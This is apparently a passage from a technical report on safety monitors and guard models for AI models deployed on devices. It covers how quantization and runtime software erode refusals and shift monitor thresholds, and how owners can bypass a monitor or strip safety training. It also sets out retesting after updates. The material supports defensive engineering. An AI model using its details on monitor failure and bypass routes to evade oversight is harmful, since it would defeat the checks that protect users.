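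Kaya traced both shifts to the specific rounding errors. Random changes of the same size to the weights had almost no effect on average. A manufacturer therefore has to compare each finished copy with its original on the same prompts. It should compare overall rates, because even 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of individual prompts without clearly changing the rate.

Some reported effects of quantization are measurement errors. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. In a keyword search, refusals appeared to fall by 4.7 points at 4 bits. After correction with human labels, harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points. An earlier version of the search had missed many refusals, partly because one family of models used curly apostrophes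 and the search looked for straight ones.

Besides compressing a model's weights, developers can save memory on a device by using fewer bits for the cache that holds the conversation so far. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters refused 93.8% of harmful requests with an uncompressed cache, 91.9% at 4 bits and 47.7% at 3 bits. A Gemma model with 9 billion parameters still refused 98.3% at 3 bits, but only 8.1% at 2 bits.

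The software that runs the model can also affect its safety. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that switching only this software changed one model's vulnerability to jailbreaks by 8.9 percentage points. A phone maker that uses different software on different phones has to test the model with each version.

Quantization can also shift a monitor's scores relative to its trigger threshold. *TamilEOT* (2026) gives the example of a small classifier that detects when a Tamil speaker has finished talking. One method of converting it to 8 bits lowered its accuracy by 4 points but barely changed its AUROC, which went from 0.904 to 0.899. The classifier still ranked the examples almost as well, but the old threshold no longer suited its scores. Choosing a new threshold can repair that kind of damage. In a larger version of the classifier, the same method lowered the AUROC from 0.922 to 0.792,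 and a new threshold can't repair that because the ranking itself got worse. Another 8-bit method did almost no harm to either version.

But 8-bit monitors can have an advantage when a manufacturer supports many chips. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran image classifiers on small computers with the kind of processor that phones use. At full precision, switching the software changed the scores for all 1,000 test images, though by too little to change any label. The 8-bit copies gave identical outputs on every chip and software version tested. If a text monitor behaved the same way, its maker could set one threshold for all devices. Language models are more complicated, so this needs checking for each monitor.

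### Updates, missing data and altered devices

When someone publishes a jailbreak, the operator of a server can change the monitor for all users at once, but a car maker has to wait for cars to install the update. If a million cars need the update and half of those still without it install it each month, 125,000 are still vulnerable after three months. Rules that don't depend on recognising an attack, such as the temperature limit, protect those cars in the meantime.

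Slow updates also increase the number of combinations of model, guard and chip in use. Three versions of the main model, three of the guard and four chips make 36 combinations, some of which may never have been tested. Manufacturers can reduce the number by shipping the main model, the guard and its thresholds as one package, which the device installs completely or not at all. Three packages on four chips leave 12 combinations to test.

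A manufacturer that keeps conversations on the device learns little about how the monitor performs. The device could report how often the monitor raised an alarm, how often a verdict was late and which fallback ran, without sending any of the user's words. The manufacturer could then see a sudden rise in alarms after an update. But these counts can't reveal unsafe answers that the monitor missed, because those look the same as safe answers in the reports.

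Test prompts can fill part of the gap. In Shekar and colleagues' system, a server sends prompts to a phone, which runs them on its own copy of the model and reports the answers, speed and temperature. When they ran the same model file on a phone and a server, both gave the same pass-or-fail result on 171 of 180 test questions. That is close enough to make server tests useful, but a difference on 5% of the questions is far too large to support a claim about a miss rate of 0.1%. Phone owners would have to agree to such tests, which use battery and can warm the phone.

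An owner with full control of a device can also remove the monitor or connect the main model directly to the loudspeaker, which defeats the no-bypass rule. Kaya points out that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safety training as well. Manufacturers can make such changes harder by having the chip run only software with a valid signature, but a safety claim for a device in its owner's possession should cover only unmodified software.

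Signatures are more useful for protecting owners from other people's changes, as in the sabotaged free models that Nakka and colleagues describe. Inspecting a model's activations for signs of tampering is less dependable. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports 71% accuracy for one such method on 14 models.

The safest place to limit actions that could hurt someone is in the equipment that carries them out. If the climate controller itself rejects a setting of 230 degrees, replacing the assistant's software doesn't remove the limit.

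### What to test again after a change

Repeating every test after every change would take too long, and some results still hold. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) updated models without changing the probes that read them. The AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases after quantization, compared with 43 to 54% after further training, depending on the method. Probes for private information degraded most. A quick check of the probe may therefore be enough after quantization, while further training calls for a full test. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired the damaged probes without new labels by realigning the new activations with the old ones.

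| What changes | What to test again | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The main model's training | The guard's miss rate on new drafts, the probe, attacks on the whole system, how often the fallback runs | Proofs and exhaustive tests of the rules |
| The main model's number format or the software that runs it | Refusals and unsafe answers compared with the original, the guard's miss rate, a quick check of the probe, speed | Proofs and exhaustive tests of the rules |
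| The guard | Its miss rate, false alarm rate, threshold and speed, and attacks on the whole system | Proofs and exhaustive tests of the rules |
| A rule or a limit | The proof or exhaustive test of that rule, and the coverage | The guard's measured error rates |
| The chip or the operating system | Times on a warm device, the watchdog timer, memory protection, the guard's scores near its threshold | Proofs about the rules' logic, but not their timing |

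Attack tests need some new prompts each round, because once engineers have fixed the misses from the last round, a perfect score on the same prompts shows only that the fixes worked.

After any of these changes, engineers should also test the connections by causing faults on purpose. They can make the monitor reject a harmless answer, return its verdict after the deadline, or crash halfway through a sentence. In each case, nothing more from the main model should reach the loudspeaker or the tools, and the right fallback should run. This takes minutes, and it would have caught the rejections that were not enforced in Zhou and colleagues' test.
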